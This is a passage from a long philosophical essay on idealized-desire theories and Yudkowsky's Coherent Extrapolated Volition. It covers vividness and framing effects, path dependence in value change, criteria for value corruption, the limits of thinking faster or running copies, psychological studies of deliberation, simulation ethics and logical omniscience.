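Allan Gibbard raised this problem for Brandt in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He imagines an honest official who refuses bribes but would take them if he dwelt vividly on what they would buy. The official already knows that money buys nice things, and dwelling on them teaches him nothing that counts against honesty. But his wish to stay honest wouldn't survive the repeated, vivid reflection on the facts that Brandt's test requires, so it is irrational by that test.

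The philosopher Neil Sinhababu's theory of desire would explain the official's change. According to a commentary by Miyazono, the theory holds that a desire's effects grow in proportion to how vividly a person senses or imagines things they associate with its object. Suppose the official's wish to be honest has a strength of 5 and his wish for luxuries a strength of 3. If he pictures both equally vividly, he stays honest. If he pictures the luxuries twice as vividly, their pull rises to 6 and he takes the bribe. Brandt could answer that the official has done only half the exercise, because picturing what honesty protects just as vividly would raise honesty's pull to 10 and he would refuse again. But this works only if he can picture both equally well. A house by the sea is much easier to imagine than a country whose citizens can trust their officials, so someone who pictured both as vividly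 as they could might still lean towards the house.

Psychologists have looked for a similar effect in experiments. *Beyond the Obvious*, a paper on mental imagery and decision-making, cites research in which vivid information disproportionately influenced people's judgments and choices. But in a 1982 review, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson found little experimental support for the effect and called it elusive.

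Vividness can also seem to improve a person's desires. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Denny is inclined to buy a grand piano, though he knows that giving the $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would probably save several lives. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives means, he would want to donate. Like the official, he would have dwelt on something he already knew until a weak desire became strong enough to outweigh a competing one. Most people would say that Denny had finally taken in the facts and that the official had given in to temptation. Since the process is the same in both cases, they would be distinguishing the two by their own view that lives matter more than pianos and honesty more than a house.

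Information can also weaken feelings. Suppose a woman loves watching magicians, knowing that they use tricks, and then learns how every trick works. The shows now bore her, though her old wish to see them involved no false belief, and a show would still delight someone who didn't know the secrets. Information can dull moral concern too. An emergency dispatcher who has taken ten thousand calls may hardly notice the fear in the next caller's voice. Similarly, an informed self who knew about every death in history might care less about each one than the actual person does.

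Losing a feeling can be good, though. Therapists treat a fear of dogs by exposing the patient to dogs, gradually and repeatedly, until the fear fades. The patient has grown used to something, as the dispatcher has, but we regret only the change in the dispatcher.

### Facts about where a value came from

Betty, another of Carlsmith's characters, feels passionate about a cause. She would reject her passion if she knew it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. Philosophers call it debunking when an explanation of how someone came to hold a value makes them stop trusting it. Like the campaigner against green shoes, Betty has a reason to reexamine the cause, but not yet to drop it.

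It is harder to reassess something a person values for its own sake. Many people love their hometown more than other towns, and would have loved a different one if they had grown up there. Carlsmith points out that attachments to families form in much the same way, and that a different evolutionary history could have produced creatures with very different values. If people had to give up every value that had a cause unrelated to the merits of the thing valued, they might be left with nothing they value for its own sake.

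One way to stop debunking from spreading this far is to ask what the person thought the value was based on. Betty thought she was responding to the merits of the cause, so the value's real origin contradicts what she believed. A mother doesn't usually think she loves her son because he is better than other children, so she can learn how evolution produced maternal love without discovering an error. This seems right, but an informed self that always had the origins of its attachments in mind might still hold all of them more loosely, even though none of them rested on a mistake.

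### The same facts in different forms

People can choose differently depending on how the same facts are presented. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this description, 72% chose the certain programme. A different group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

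Brandt tried to exclude effects of this kind. On Velleman's account, Brandt counted a change in desire only if it came from the content of the information. Velleman objected that a person can think about a fact only in some form, such as a sentence, a number or a picture, and that the same fact moves people differently in different forms. If so, the content never acts alone, and knowing "all the facts" doesn't determine a single set of desires. The problem also affects theories that require full and vivid information, because their defenders have to say how vivid it should be.

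Giving the informed self each fact in every form would help with the two descriptions of the disease, since anyone who saw both could notice that they were equivalent. But noticing this doesn't tell a person which of their two reactions to keep. Someone would also have to decide how many photographs of malaria wards should go with each table of statistics and, if the person takes things in one at a time, what comes first.

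### Two orders, two wishes

Path dependence means that the result varies with the order in which someone meets facts and arguments. Suppose Nora has inherited some money and is about to read two accurate books, a memoir by a famine survivor and a history of officials stealing foreign aid. Her concern for strangers, which she has for its own sake, starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Her current level of concern affects how she responds to each book:

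- The memoir raises her concern by 4 if it is at 5 or above, because she is ready to be moved. Otherwise, it raises her concern by only 1.
- The history lowers her concern by 4 if it is below 7, because she concludes that helping strangers is for fools. At 7 or above, it lowers her concern by only 1, because she sees theft as a problem to fix.

| Order | Start | After the first book | After the second book |
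|---|---|---|---|
| Memoir, then history | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| History, then memoir | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The Nora who reads the memoir first wants to give most of the money away, and the Nora who reads the history first wants to keep it. Both know the same facts, and neither has made a factual mistake or forgotten anything. If they reread the memoir and the history, in either order, the generous Nora ends at 9 or 10 and the other at 1 or 0, so Brandt's repeated reflection would drive them further apart.

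I invented these numbers, but the pattern is familiar. Carlsmith gives the example of meeting Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca, and end up with different friends and interests than you would have had otherwise. He thinks this might still happen to people who eventually learn everything.

Correct reasoning about probabilities doesn't have this problem. When Fred hears that a jeweller visited box A and that the jeweller only mended a hinge, he should reach the same final probability in either order. But what Nora learns changes how much she cares, which affects how she responds to whatever she learns next. An AI could therefore update all her factual beliefs perfectly and still have two incompatible accounts of what she would want.

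Sobel's ice-cream testers could clean the taster's palate between flavours, so that one flavour didn't affect how the next one tasted. To undo a book's effect on Nora's concern for strangers before she reads the next, someone would have to decide what level of concern to reset her to.

### When a change counts as corruption

Shemmer reports Rosati's worry that becoming fully informed changes a personality so much that it might introduce repugnant traits. Guarding against this would require a way to recognize corruption. Three criteria seem natural, but each fails.

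An earlier self's objection to a change is an imperfect test of corruption. The test fits a case of Carlsmith's in which a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn to your dismay that the novel would convert you too, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. But people can also object to becoming better. Shemmer's man on the island would object to losing his hatred of gay people, and most people would be glad that he lost it. The test can also miss corruption, since someone might be happy to stare at a pattern of whirling pixels that was about to rewrite their opinions.

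Another possible test, whether the later self objects, is unreliable because corruption often removes the objection along with the old value. After reading the novel, you would think it had shown you a better way to live. Carlsmith makes the same point about a machine that produces bliss so intense that regular users come to regard time spent in it as the highest good. He calls this kind of self-approval "too cheap", because almost any process that changes your values can also make you approve of the process. Later selves also sometimes object to changes that weren't corruption. A man might visit a slaughterhouse out of curiosity, give up meat because of what he sees, and miss it so much that he wishes he had never gone.

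Perhaps we should judge a change in values by whether it came about through reasons. That test would rule out the whirling pixels, but it would also rule out curing a fear of dogs by exposure, which works by habit. It would allow the novel, whose readers can explain exactly why they became egoists. Reasons can also permit a change without requiring it. In one of Shemmer's examples, a person's informed self converts to a religion, which is a reasonable response to the facts but not the only one. He converted for reasons, but they don't explain why he converted when he could just as reasonably have stayed as he was.

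Carlsmith considers a more exact version of the test, which is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If a fiery speaker called Bob could convince you of anything, you should distrust what he has convinced you of. But love of your hometown fails this test, since you would have come to love another town just as easily. The egoist novel passes, because a different message in the same prose might have had no effect.

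You might hope that combining the criteria would work where each one fails:

| Change | Earlier self objects | Later self objects | Bypasses reasons | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novel turns an altruist into an egoist | Yes | No | No | Corruption |
| Two weeks on an island end a man's hatred | Yes | No | Mostly | Improvement |
| A man gives up meat and wishes he had never learned why | No | Yes | No | Not corruption |
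| Exposure cures a fear of dogs | No | No | Yes | Improvement |

The man on the island meets every criterion of corruption that the novel's reader meets, and mostly meets one more, because his change largely bypassed reasons. So any rule that counts the novel's effect as corruption must also count the man's loss of hatred as corruption, unless it favours changes that bypass reasons. Most people judge the two cases differently because they think hatred is bad and concern for others is good.

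A full-information theory gives no independent way to tell whether information has corrupted a person's values. If someone persuades you that two plus two is five, you can check the arithmetic and see that you were misled. But Carlsmith points out that if your informed attitudes are what make things valuable for you, there is no separate truth about value to check them against. The builders of an AI could supply their own standard, but then the result would depend partly on their values.

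### Filtering what the informed self learns

The simplest precaution is to keep corrupting material out of the extrapolation. Yudkowsky allows for something like this when he suggests that CEV might exclude some of the ways ideas spread as not worth extrapolating. For instance, it wouldn't search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

A broad filter would exclude much more than bad television. Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* turned many readers against slavery by making them imagine cruelties they already knew about in outline. A rule against persuasive fiction would exclude it along with the egoist novel. A rule against imagining things vividly would keep Denny from picturing the lives he could save and the official from picturing the house. A filter that allowed the first but not the second would have to include a view about which desires deserve strengthening.

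If that standard comes from the person's present attitudes, a fanatic could filter out everything that might weaken the fanaticism. Carlsmith notes that some people might well endorse procedures that fix their beliefs very early and leave them permanently ignorant. If it comes from the informed self's attitudes, the AI has to choose what that self learns before it can ask what should be left out. That choice can affect the answer, since an informed self that had already read the egoist novel would probably recommend it.

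The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes in a footnote, thinks we can choose between idealizations only by considering the results they give, which requires an independent standard of practical reason. Sobel disagrees because he thinks the aim of making an accurate forecast can guide the choice.

Sobel's standard gives a reason to keep the secrets from the woman who loves conjuring, because once she knows them she can't accurately feel what the show would be like for someone who doesn't. It gives no such reason in the official's case, since his picture of the house by the sea and his forecast of how much he would enjoy it may both be perfectly accurate. A standard that admitted any information that improved the forecast would admit that picture.

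### Separating the reader from the judge

Another remedy is to let the AI learn things that the advising version of the person does not. In a jury trial, a judge can hear disputed evidence and decide whether the jury should hear it too. Similarly, the AI could read the egoist novel and summarize its arguments for a model of the altruist who hasn't read it. Good arguments should still be persuasive in summary, but if the novel persuades through its prose, a summary should remove most of its power.

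This is a useful check, but the summary is another presentation of the facts, so it raises Velleman's problem again. A summary of the famine memoir might not move Nora because it omits what the famine was like, which may be what she needed to understand. The altruist also has to trust a summary written by something that has read the whole book. When a choice depends on knowledge by acquaintance, a model that has only the summary may be unable to judge at all.

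### Trusting only what recurs

An AI could also run the extrapolation many times, presenting the facts in a different order each time, and act only on the wishes that appear in nearly every run. The result would then not depend on which book Nora happened to open first. The AI can't try every order, since even 20 facts can come in more than two billion billion orders, but a large random sample would show which wishes were stable.

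The drawback is that the stable wishes may give the AI little guidance. Half of the Noras want to give the money away and half want to keep it, so the AI doesn't learn what to do with her inheritance. It might learn that none of them wants anyone to steal aid meant for famine victims. Carlsmith expects at least this much agreement among his idealized selves. He doubts that many of them would want to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as possible.

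Agreement across orders doesn't rule out corruption, though. If the egoist novel converts everyone who reads it, and every version of the person eventually reads it, egoism will appear in every run. Carlsmith raises a more exotic case, an idea that takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever he does to avoid it. If we checked only for recurring wishes, we would trust that idea most.

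### Letting distant selves veto but not command

Yudkowsky suggests that a distant future self, whom people today can't understand, might be able to stop an act but not order one. He wants much higher standards of predictability and agreement before the AI carries out a specific positive plan that nobody today can follow. This rule limits the damage if information has corrupted the distant self, so the official's corrupted self couldn't order the AI to arrange bribes for him.

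A corrupted self could still object to an anti-corruption law, and its veto can block a real improvement. The rule favours leaving things as they are, which is a poor default for people whose situation is terrible.

An idealized self that can only veto options can still end up choosing the outcome. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants a world full of tiny mirror-like machines with light bouncing between them, and can't explain why to the original Carlsmith. He warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity". If he objects just as strongly to every world except the one he wants, then honouring all his warnings means building the machines.

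Yudkowsky has a partial answer, because he requires less agreement to rule out a narrow range of possible futures than to steer humanity into such a range. Joe's objections together rule out nearly every future, so they should need as much agreement as steering humanity into a narrow range would. But this requires the AI to consider his objections together, not one at a time, and to measure what share of possible futures each one rules out.

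## Thinking faster, thinking longer and thinking better

Carlsmith's idealized self has a brain the size of a galaxy, while the person trying to reach a banana has only an extra week to think. Yudkowsky's phrase "thought faster" covers both, because he stretched it to include thinking smarter. It combines three different changes:

- Having the same thoughts sooner. Someone who would have worked out the three-rope method by next Sunday works it out this afternoon. This is serial speedup, which runs the same sequence of thoughts in less time.
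- Having more thoughts of the same kind. Someone who would have settled for the ropes and sticks keeps thinking for another week and finds the three-rope method.
- Having thoughts that were out of reach before. With extra neurons, someone might follow an argument too long for any unmodified human to keep in mind.

### Speed without a deadline

Speeding up a chain of thought doesn't change its conclusion, just as a calculator with a faster chip gives the same answers. Speed affects the result only when something cuts the thinking short. If a monkey will take the banana at noon, a slow thinker has to settle for using the ropes and sticks, while a fast one has time to find the better plan. Thinking can also end because of the effort it takes, as when Rawls's rational person stops deliberating once more thought isn't worthwhile.

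An AI that extrapolates someone's volition faces no such deadline, because it decides how much thinking the modelled person does. A year of thinking leads to the same conclusion whether the AI runs it at normal speed or a million times faster. "Thought faster" therefore changes the result only if the person thinks for longer in subjective time, measured by how much thinking they get done, or becomes better at thinking.

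Speed can even be a handicap if the rest of the world doesn't keep up. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which imagines a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human brain and watching a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. A one-metre fall takes just under half a second, so the wait would be closer to an hour and a quarter. To find out whether a rope would hold, the mind would have to wait just as long for the test. Unless the AI sped up a simulated world as well, the fast thinker would have far more time to speculate but no more chances to try things out.

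Speeding up only part of a mind could give it a new ability. If a person reasoned a thousand times faster but forgot things at the usual rate, they could get much further into an argument before losing track of how it began.

### What extra time can and cannot buy

According to Bostrom, an AI running a million times faster than a human brain could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a subjective year would take about 31.5 seconds, and a thousand would take a little under nine hours.

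In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) doubted that more thinking time alone would achieve much. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living", though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might do better. He called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, but he found it hard to describe. Bostrom's book makes a similar distinction. As summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster, while a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans can't do in practice and needn't be any faster.

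A person has advantages that a dog lacks, such as language and writing. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, a message to an online discussion, pointed out that anyone of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computation, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. In principle, then, an ordinary person could work through by hand every step in a genius's brain. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, answered that a sped-up brain counts as superintelligent if intelligence means raw computing power, but not if it means what he called "smartness". Hal Finney, whom Hara Ra (1997) quoted in the same discussion, had argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity, however long they thought about it.

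Finney's claim is hard to test, but the scrap-paper argument doesn't refute it in the sense that matters for volition. Suppose Fred spends ten thousand years calculating, step by step, what a great moral philosopher would conclude. The conclusion he writes on the last sheet is the philosopher's. Fred may not understand it, and it may not change his own wishes.

Extra time also helps less than one might expect when the possibilities multiply. Suppose you are deciding which friends to invite to a party, and its success depends on the exact combination of guests. Each friend you consider doubles the number of possible guest lists. If you can judge one list a minute, you can judge 2,400 in a 40-hour week, enough to cover every combination of 11 friends (2,048 lists). At a million times the speed, you could judge 2.4 billion lists in the same week, enough for 31 friends (about 2.1 billion lists).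 The speedup adds only 20 friends because doubling a number 20 times multiplies it by about a million.

With 40 friends there are about 1.1 trillion lists, and the fast thinker would need nearly nine years of 40-hour weeks. But suppose you notice that your friends fall into four groups of ten who never talk to each other. You can then judge each group separately, which leaves 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 lists and takes under two weeks at ordinary speed. Noticing the groups helps more than thinking a million times faster. More time is enough only for someone who would eventually notice them, and anyone else would need a different kind of mind.

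### Why copies are a poor substitute for time

An AI could also supply more thinking by running many copies of a person at once. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the general reason in 1967. If a fraction *s* of a task has to happen in sequence, and *N* workers share the rest perfectly, the most they can speed it up is:

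speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

| Copies | 10% must happen in sequence | 1% must happen in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 times faster | 9.2 times faster |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times faster | 91 times faster |
| 1,000,000 | Just under 10 times faster | Just under 100 times faster |

If a tenth of the work is sequential, even a million copies can't finish it more than ten times faster than one copy, because the sequential part takes just as long however many copies there are. Amdahl's law, which gives this limit, leaves out the time the copies spend talking to each other.

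Much of the thinking that changes people's values seems to be sequential. You have to be convinced by the moral reasons for not eating meat before you can ask what else they would require you to give up, and the answer may make you reconsider them. If half of a thousand-year deliberation is sequential, no number of copies of the thinker could finish it in under five hundred years. Copies are more useful for checking a conclusion or searching widely for objections.

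Each additional century of thought may also be worth less than the last. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organized. Others thought that earlier scientists had simply made the easiest discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments needed little more than a few wires, while each later one was far more complicated. None of the commenters had data that could decide between these explanations. Bad organization would slow a crowd of copies but not one fast thinker. A shortage of easy discoveries would slow both, so a person's second century of reflection might change their mind much less than their first.

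### Evidence on whether deliberation improves judgement

More time helps with problems that have a right answer. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to look for mistakes in grandmasters' games, and reported in 2003 that the players made more and larger mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones. Mistakes in preferences are harder to define.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared preferences with expert opinion. In their first study, 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams. The jams had come 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 when seven trained tasters rated them for the magazine *Consumer Reports*, according to JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each student's ratings and the experts', where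 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, which relies on a popular book by Jonah Lehrer, gives a correlation of 0.55 for the students who only tasted and rated, and about 0.11 for those who wrote down reasons.

In the second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, while others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analyzing reasons draws people's attention to poor criteria, and that rating every feature makes the options seem more alike.

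Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard here, because a student who prefers the 44th-ranked jam isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded that giving reasons might make people's attitudes better informed and less impulsive, so they let students choose a poster to take home. Three weeks later, students who had analyzed their reasons were less happy with their choice than those who hadn't. This is closer to the predictable regret that Yudkowsky wants an AI to prevent.

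The evidence is mixed. The jam study had only about 25 students in each group. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, reported that deliberation makes people's preferences less consistent. But Dijksterhuis's related and better-known claim, that people choose better between complicated options after a distraction than after careful thought, has held up badly. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested it on 399 people in 2015 and found no benefit from distraction. According to *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey's review of a 2023 book by Ben Newell and David Shanks, they argue more broadly that much of the evidence for unconscious decision-making fails to replicate.

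If the jam effect is real, its implications for "thought faster" depend on its cause. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes one common explanation, that the conscious mind can hold only about seven pieces of information at a time and so copes badly with complex decisions. More time wouldn't remove that limit, but more neurons might. If the students instead fixed on the first reasons that came to mind, another week of tasting might have corrected them.

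A few minutes of writing about jam is also very different from a year of reflection. Professional philosophers come closer to long deliberation, since many have thought about moral problems for decades. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave about 320 of them pairs of moral cases. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case you can save them by pushing a man off a bridge into its path, and in the other by switching it to a side track where it would kill one person. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge the switch more harshly. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected some 750 other academics and 1,400 people outside universities. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

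In 2015 the same two researchers repeated the trolley test with about 500 philosophers and a comparison group of other academics. They added a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which describes the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. Some participants had to wait before answering, and the researchers encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The delay didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew the problems already, called themselves experts on them, or said they already had a stable opinion.

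Other psychologists had found similar order effects in people without philosophical training, so the finding doesn't rest on these two studies alone. The comparison with philosophers depends on them much more, and the enforced delay lasted only seconds. Even so, the studies count against the idea that thinking for longer is enough. Years of study didn't protect the philosophers from an influence that most of them would call irrelevant, so another thousand years of the same kind of study might not either. The studies don't test what would happen if a person spent a year on one case, with a record of everything they had said about it before.

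### How long is long enough

In Yudkowsky's description of the procedure, a person thinks for a year and then grows up for fifty more. At a million times normal speed, all 51 years would take about 27 minutes, so the person would limit the length of the deliberation far more than computing time would.

Fatigue is one problem with thinking for longer. Vinge guessed that a human-like mind running a million times faster would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 subjective years, so his guess is generous about the mind's endurance, and nobody knows how a human mind would cope with even two hundred years. An AI could return the modelled person to a rested state every morning while keeping their memories. But if this also removed boredom, which helps people decide when to drop a question, the person might spend a century on a single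 objection.

The person would also be lonely. If a friend at normal speed took two seconds to reply, someone thinking a million times faster would experience a 23-day wait. Yudkowsky didn't want the AI to model people who make their decisions alone in a padded cell, so the AI would have to provide companions who think equally fast, and the result would depend partly on whom it chose.

More thinking doesn't always make people surer of their views. Yudkowsky says he used to be a libertarian who ruled out even the slightest touch without consent. Then, he writes, "I learned more, thought longer, and now I'm not sure." In his terms, more thought increased the spread of his volition.

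A view may seem to have settled when it hasn't. Suppose two people's concern for wild animals, on a scale from 0 to 10, starts at 0 and rises by 1 point in the first year of thinking. The first person's yearly gain then halves each year, to ½, then ¼ and so on, so their concern never goes above 2. The second person gains ½ a point in the second year, ⅓ in the third and so on. By the hundredth year, their concern is 5.2 and rising by only 0.01 a year, so an AI might conclude that it has settled. But after ten thousand years it would be 9.8. At a million times normal speed, those extra years would take less than four days.

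Carlsmith finds a deeper problem with choosing where to stop. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he considers a definition on which something is valuable for you if you would want it after ten copies of you had thought about it for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step for just as long. He then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more levels of checking, and compares this to a game of naming the largest number, in which nobody can give a final answer.

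He adds that his problem concerns a definition of value, and that people choosing a process to run with limited resources don't face it. That helps CEV, because the AI only has to stop at a sensible point. It could compare what people would want after ten, a hundred and a thousand years of thinking, and act only on wishes that stay the same at all three points. This check can fail, though, as it does for the person who slowly comes to care about wild animals.

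Longer deliberation also increases distance, which is a reason to stop early. Yudkowsky would let medium-distance volitions decide whether to go further. These would be people who had thought much longer than we have, but not so long that we couldn't follow them. He could imagine handing the world to a volition nobody understands, but wrote, "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason."

### Whether the deliberator is a person

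To find out what Nora would want after 51 more years, an AI might run a detailed model of her for 51 subjective years. If the model is detailed enough to think all her thoughts, it may be conscious, in which case someone would live through those years without having agreed to it. Running the model a million times faster than real time would finish the simulation in 27 minutes, but a conscious model would still experience all 51 years.

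Doing this once for each of eight billion people would create about 400 billion years of experience. To measure how much the results varied, an AI would need to run each person many times. At the end of each run, it would have to delete the person, leave them paused, or find them somewhere to live.

Yudkowsky answers that he can imagine other people and roughly predict what they would do without creating new people in his head. An AI might do the same much more accurately. This is plausible for broad conclusions. You can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting any of the moves. Similarly, the AI could search for the important arguments itself and predict whether Nora would accept them, instead of running a model of her until it produces them. This should work well if her final view depends on a few arguments, but less well if it would come from living with an idea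 for decades.

Yudkowsky admits that a ban on conscious simulations might bias the results, or stop the extrapolation from getting started. He also worries that it might prevent the AI from predicting what people would decide about particular moral questions, such as what counts as a "sentient" simulation. To predict how people would answer after long reflection, the AI might have to model them examining their own experience in great detail, and such a model is the kind most likely to be conscious. But the AI needs the answer before it starts, to know which models to avoid. In 2004 Yudkowsky had no solution and told his questioner to ask again in a year. Until someone finds one, the AI could limit itself to models so crude that hardly anyone would think them conscious, but its predictions about what people would come to want would be much vaguer.

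## Logical omniscience and knowing one's own commitments

A logically omniscient person believes everything that follows from what they believe. Nora will never reach this state, however long an AI runs its model of her, because she will always have more consequences to draw. Rawls and Railton require less of their informed people, who only have to avoid errors of reasoning, and leaving a proof unfinished is not an error.

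### The closure rule

The problem comes from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. Its founding text is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Write K_c A for "person c knows that A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the rule in roughly this form, where Γ is any set of statements:

If K_c B for every statement B in Γ, and A follows logically from Γ, then K_c A.

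Under logical omniscience, people know all the logical consequences of what they know. Hintikka's account of knowledge implies this, because it treats knowing something as having information that rules out every possibility in which it is false. In the encyclopedia's example, Zoe hears a hen clucking in the yard but can't see whether a silent dog is there too. Her information leaves two possibilities, a hen with a dog and a hen alone. Both include a hen, so Zoe knows there is a hen, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog. Truths of logic hold in every possibility, so on this account Zoe knows all of them, including those too long for her to read.

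The same result follows from two principles that nearly every system of epistemic logic includes. The first is that everyone knows every theorem. The second is that anyone who knows both A and "if A, then B" also knows B, or in symbols K_c(A → B) → (K_c A → K_c B). Suppose "if A, then B" is a theorem and Zoe knows A. She knows the theorem by the first principle, so she knows B by the second, however hard the theorem is to prove.

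Hintikka saw that a person "may fail to see that p entails q". At first he kept the rule that people know everything that follows from what they know, and changed only the vocabulary. Because calling someone inconsistent ordinarily suggests irrationality or dishonesty, he called the denial of a distant consequence "indefensible" instead. Critics replied that this still sounds like blame, when the person's only fault is limited reasoning power. In the 1970s he allowed that people may consider a situation possible even though it contains a contradiction too well hidden for them to notice. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that neither of Hintikka's responses works. Other logicians apply the rule only to implicit knowledge, and say that a person knows something explicitly when they are also aware of it.

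### Is a theorem a new fact?

Rawls's example of a person who wants to prove that π is algebraic shows why this matters for the two clauses. A number is algebraic if it solves an equation built from whole numbers and powers of x, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π solves no such equation. A mathematician in 1881 might have hoped to prove the opposite while already knowing all the mathematics that Lindemann would use. A model of him would lose this desire if an AI told it the result, which looks like "knew more", or if the AI let it think until it found the proof, which looks like "thought faster".

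On Hintikka's account of knowledge, a man who learns Lindemann's theorem has only thought longer, because the theorem rules out no possibility and so contains no information. But if he had wasted twenty years trying to prove the opposite, he would certainly say he had learned something. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, asks how deduction can teach us anything if the conclusion is already implicit in the premises. Socrates suggests in Plato's *Meno* that it teaches us nothing, but Parikh finds this answer unsatisfying. He points out that it would mean anyone who knows the Peano axioms, the standard basic assumptions about whole numbers, knows every theorem that follows from them. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If some even number is an exception, a finite amount of arithmetic proves it, so a logically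 omniscient schoolchild would know about it. Mathematicians have had to search by computer, and have checked every even number up to four billion billion without finding an exception.

*Whose expected value?* (Clifton, 2025) offers a cleaner way to separate "knew more" from "thought faster". Clifton wants to explain what people in the effective altruism movement mean when they speak of "the" expected value of a charitable project, as if it were a fact about the world. Clifton suggests they mean the value that an ideal agent would calculate from our evidence using vastly more powerful reasoning. On this view, we should match our own estimates to our best guess about that agent's. Probability theory has a similar rule, that your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold after seeing more evidence. In Clifton's version the evidence stays the same and only the reasoning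 improves. If we define "thought faster" as better reasoning from fixed evidence, Lindemann's theorem falls under that clause.

Arbital's version of "knew more" again blurs the distinction between knowledge and reasoning, because everything the AI knows includes every theorem it has proved. This hardly matters for π, but it matters more for moral conclusions, which the AI should keep out of the facts it supplies. If a conclusion follows from a person's own moral views and ordinary facts, the AI can leave the person to reach it by thinking.

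### What Jones is committed to believing

Isaac Levi described someone who hasn't yet noticed a consequence differently, using a distinction between commitment and performance. Olsson, in *Knowledge and Inquiry*, counts this distinction as one of four cornerstones of Levi's theory of knowledge. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, explains it with the example of Jones, who fully believes that Bill is Joe's father. This can mean that Jones is committed to believing it. It can also mean that he has at least some of the dispositions that go with believing it, such as a readiness to put Joe on the list for a party for Bill's children, or that he has actually shown them, for instance by answering "yes" when asked.

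Jones then learns that Joe is married to Sue. From that moment he is committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, though he may not have worked it out. When he does, his performance improves but his commitments stay the same. Levi attributes the gap between commitment and performance to poor memory, limited computing capacity and emotional disturbance, and holds that a rational person is obliged to try to narrow it, though nobody closes it completely. Full performance is an ideal state, like equilibrium in economics, that people can use to see where they fall short.

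On this view, a Jones who thought faster would only fulfill commitments the actual Jones already has, which gives the actual Jones an excellent reason to listen to him. A volition can also be very distant on Yudkowsky's measure without departing from the person's commitments. For example, a ten-thousand-page proof from axioms Jones accepts would be extremely hard to explain to him, but it wouldn't change what he is committed to.

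But almost everyone has some beliefs that contradict each other, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose Jones also believes that he had lunch with Bill yesterday and that Sue's father-in-law died ten years ago. Strictly, he is then committed to believing that the moon is made of cheese. An idealized Jones who drew every consequence of his beliefs would be useless, so he has to give up some of them first.

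Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic is a theory of what follows from what, not of how to change your mind. Jones can use logic to work out that his four beliefs about Bill, Joe, Sue and the lunch can't all be true, but not to work out which one is false. Even when beliefs are consistent, a surprising consequence may be a good reason to drop a premise, as when someone follows an argument to the conclusion that motion is impossible and decides that a step must be wrong. In Jones's case, more evidence will usually settle the matter, since he can ask Sue.

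### Do values create commitments too?

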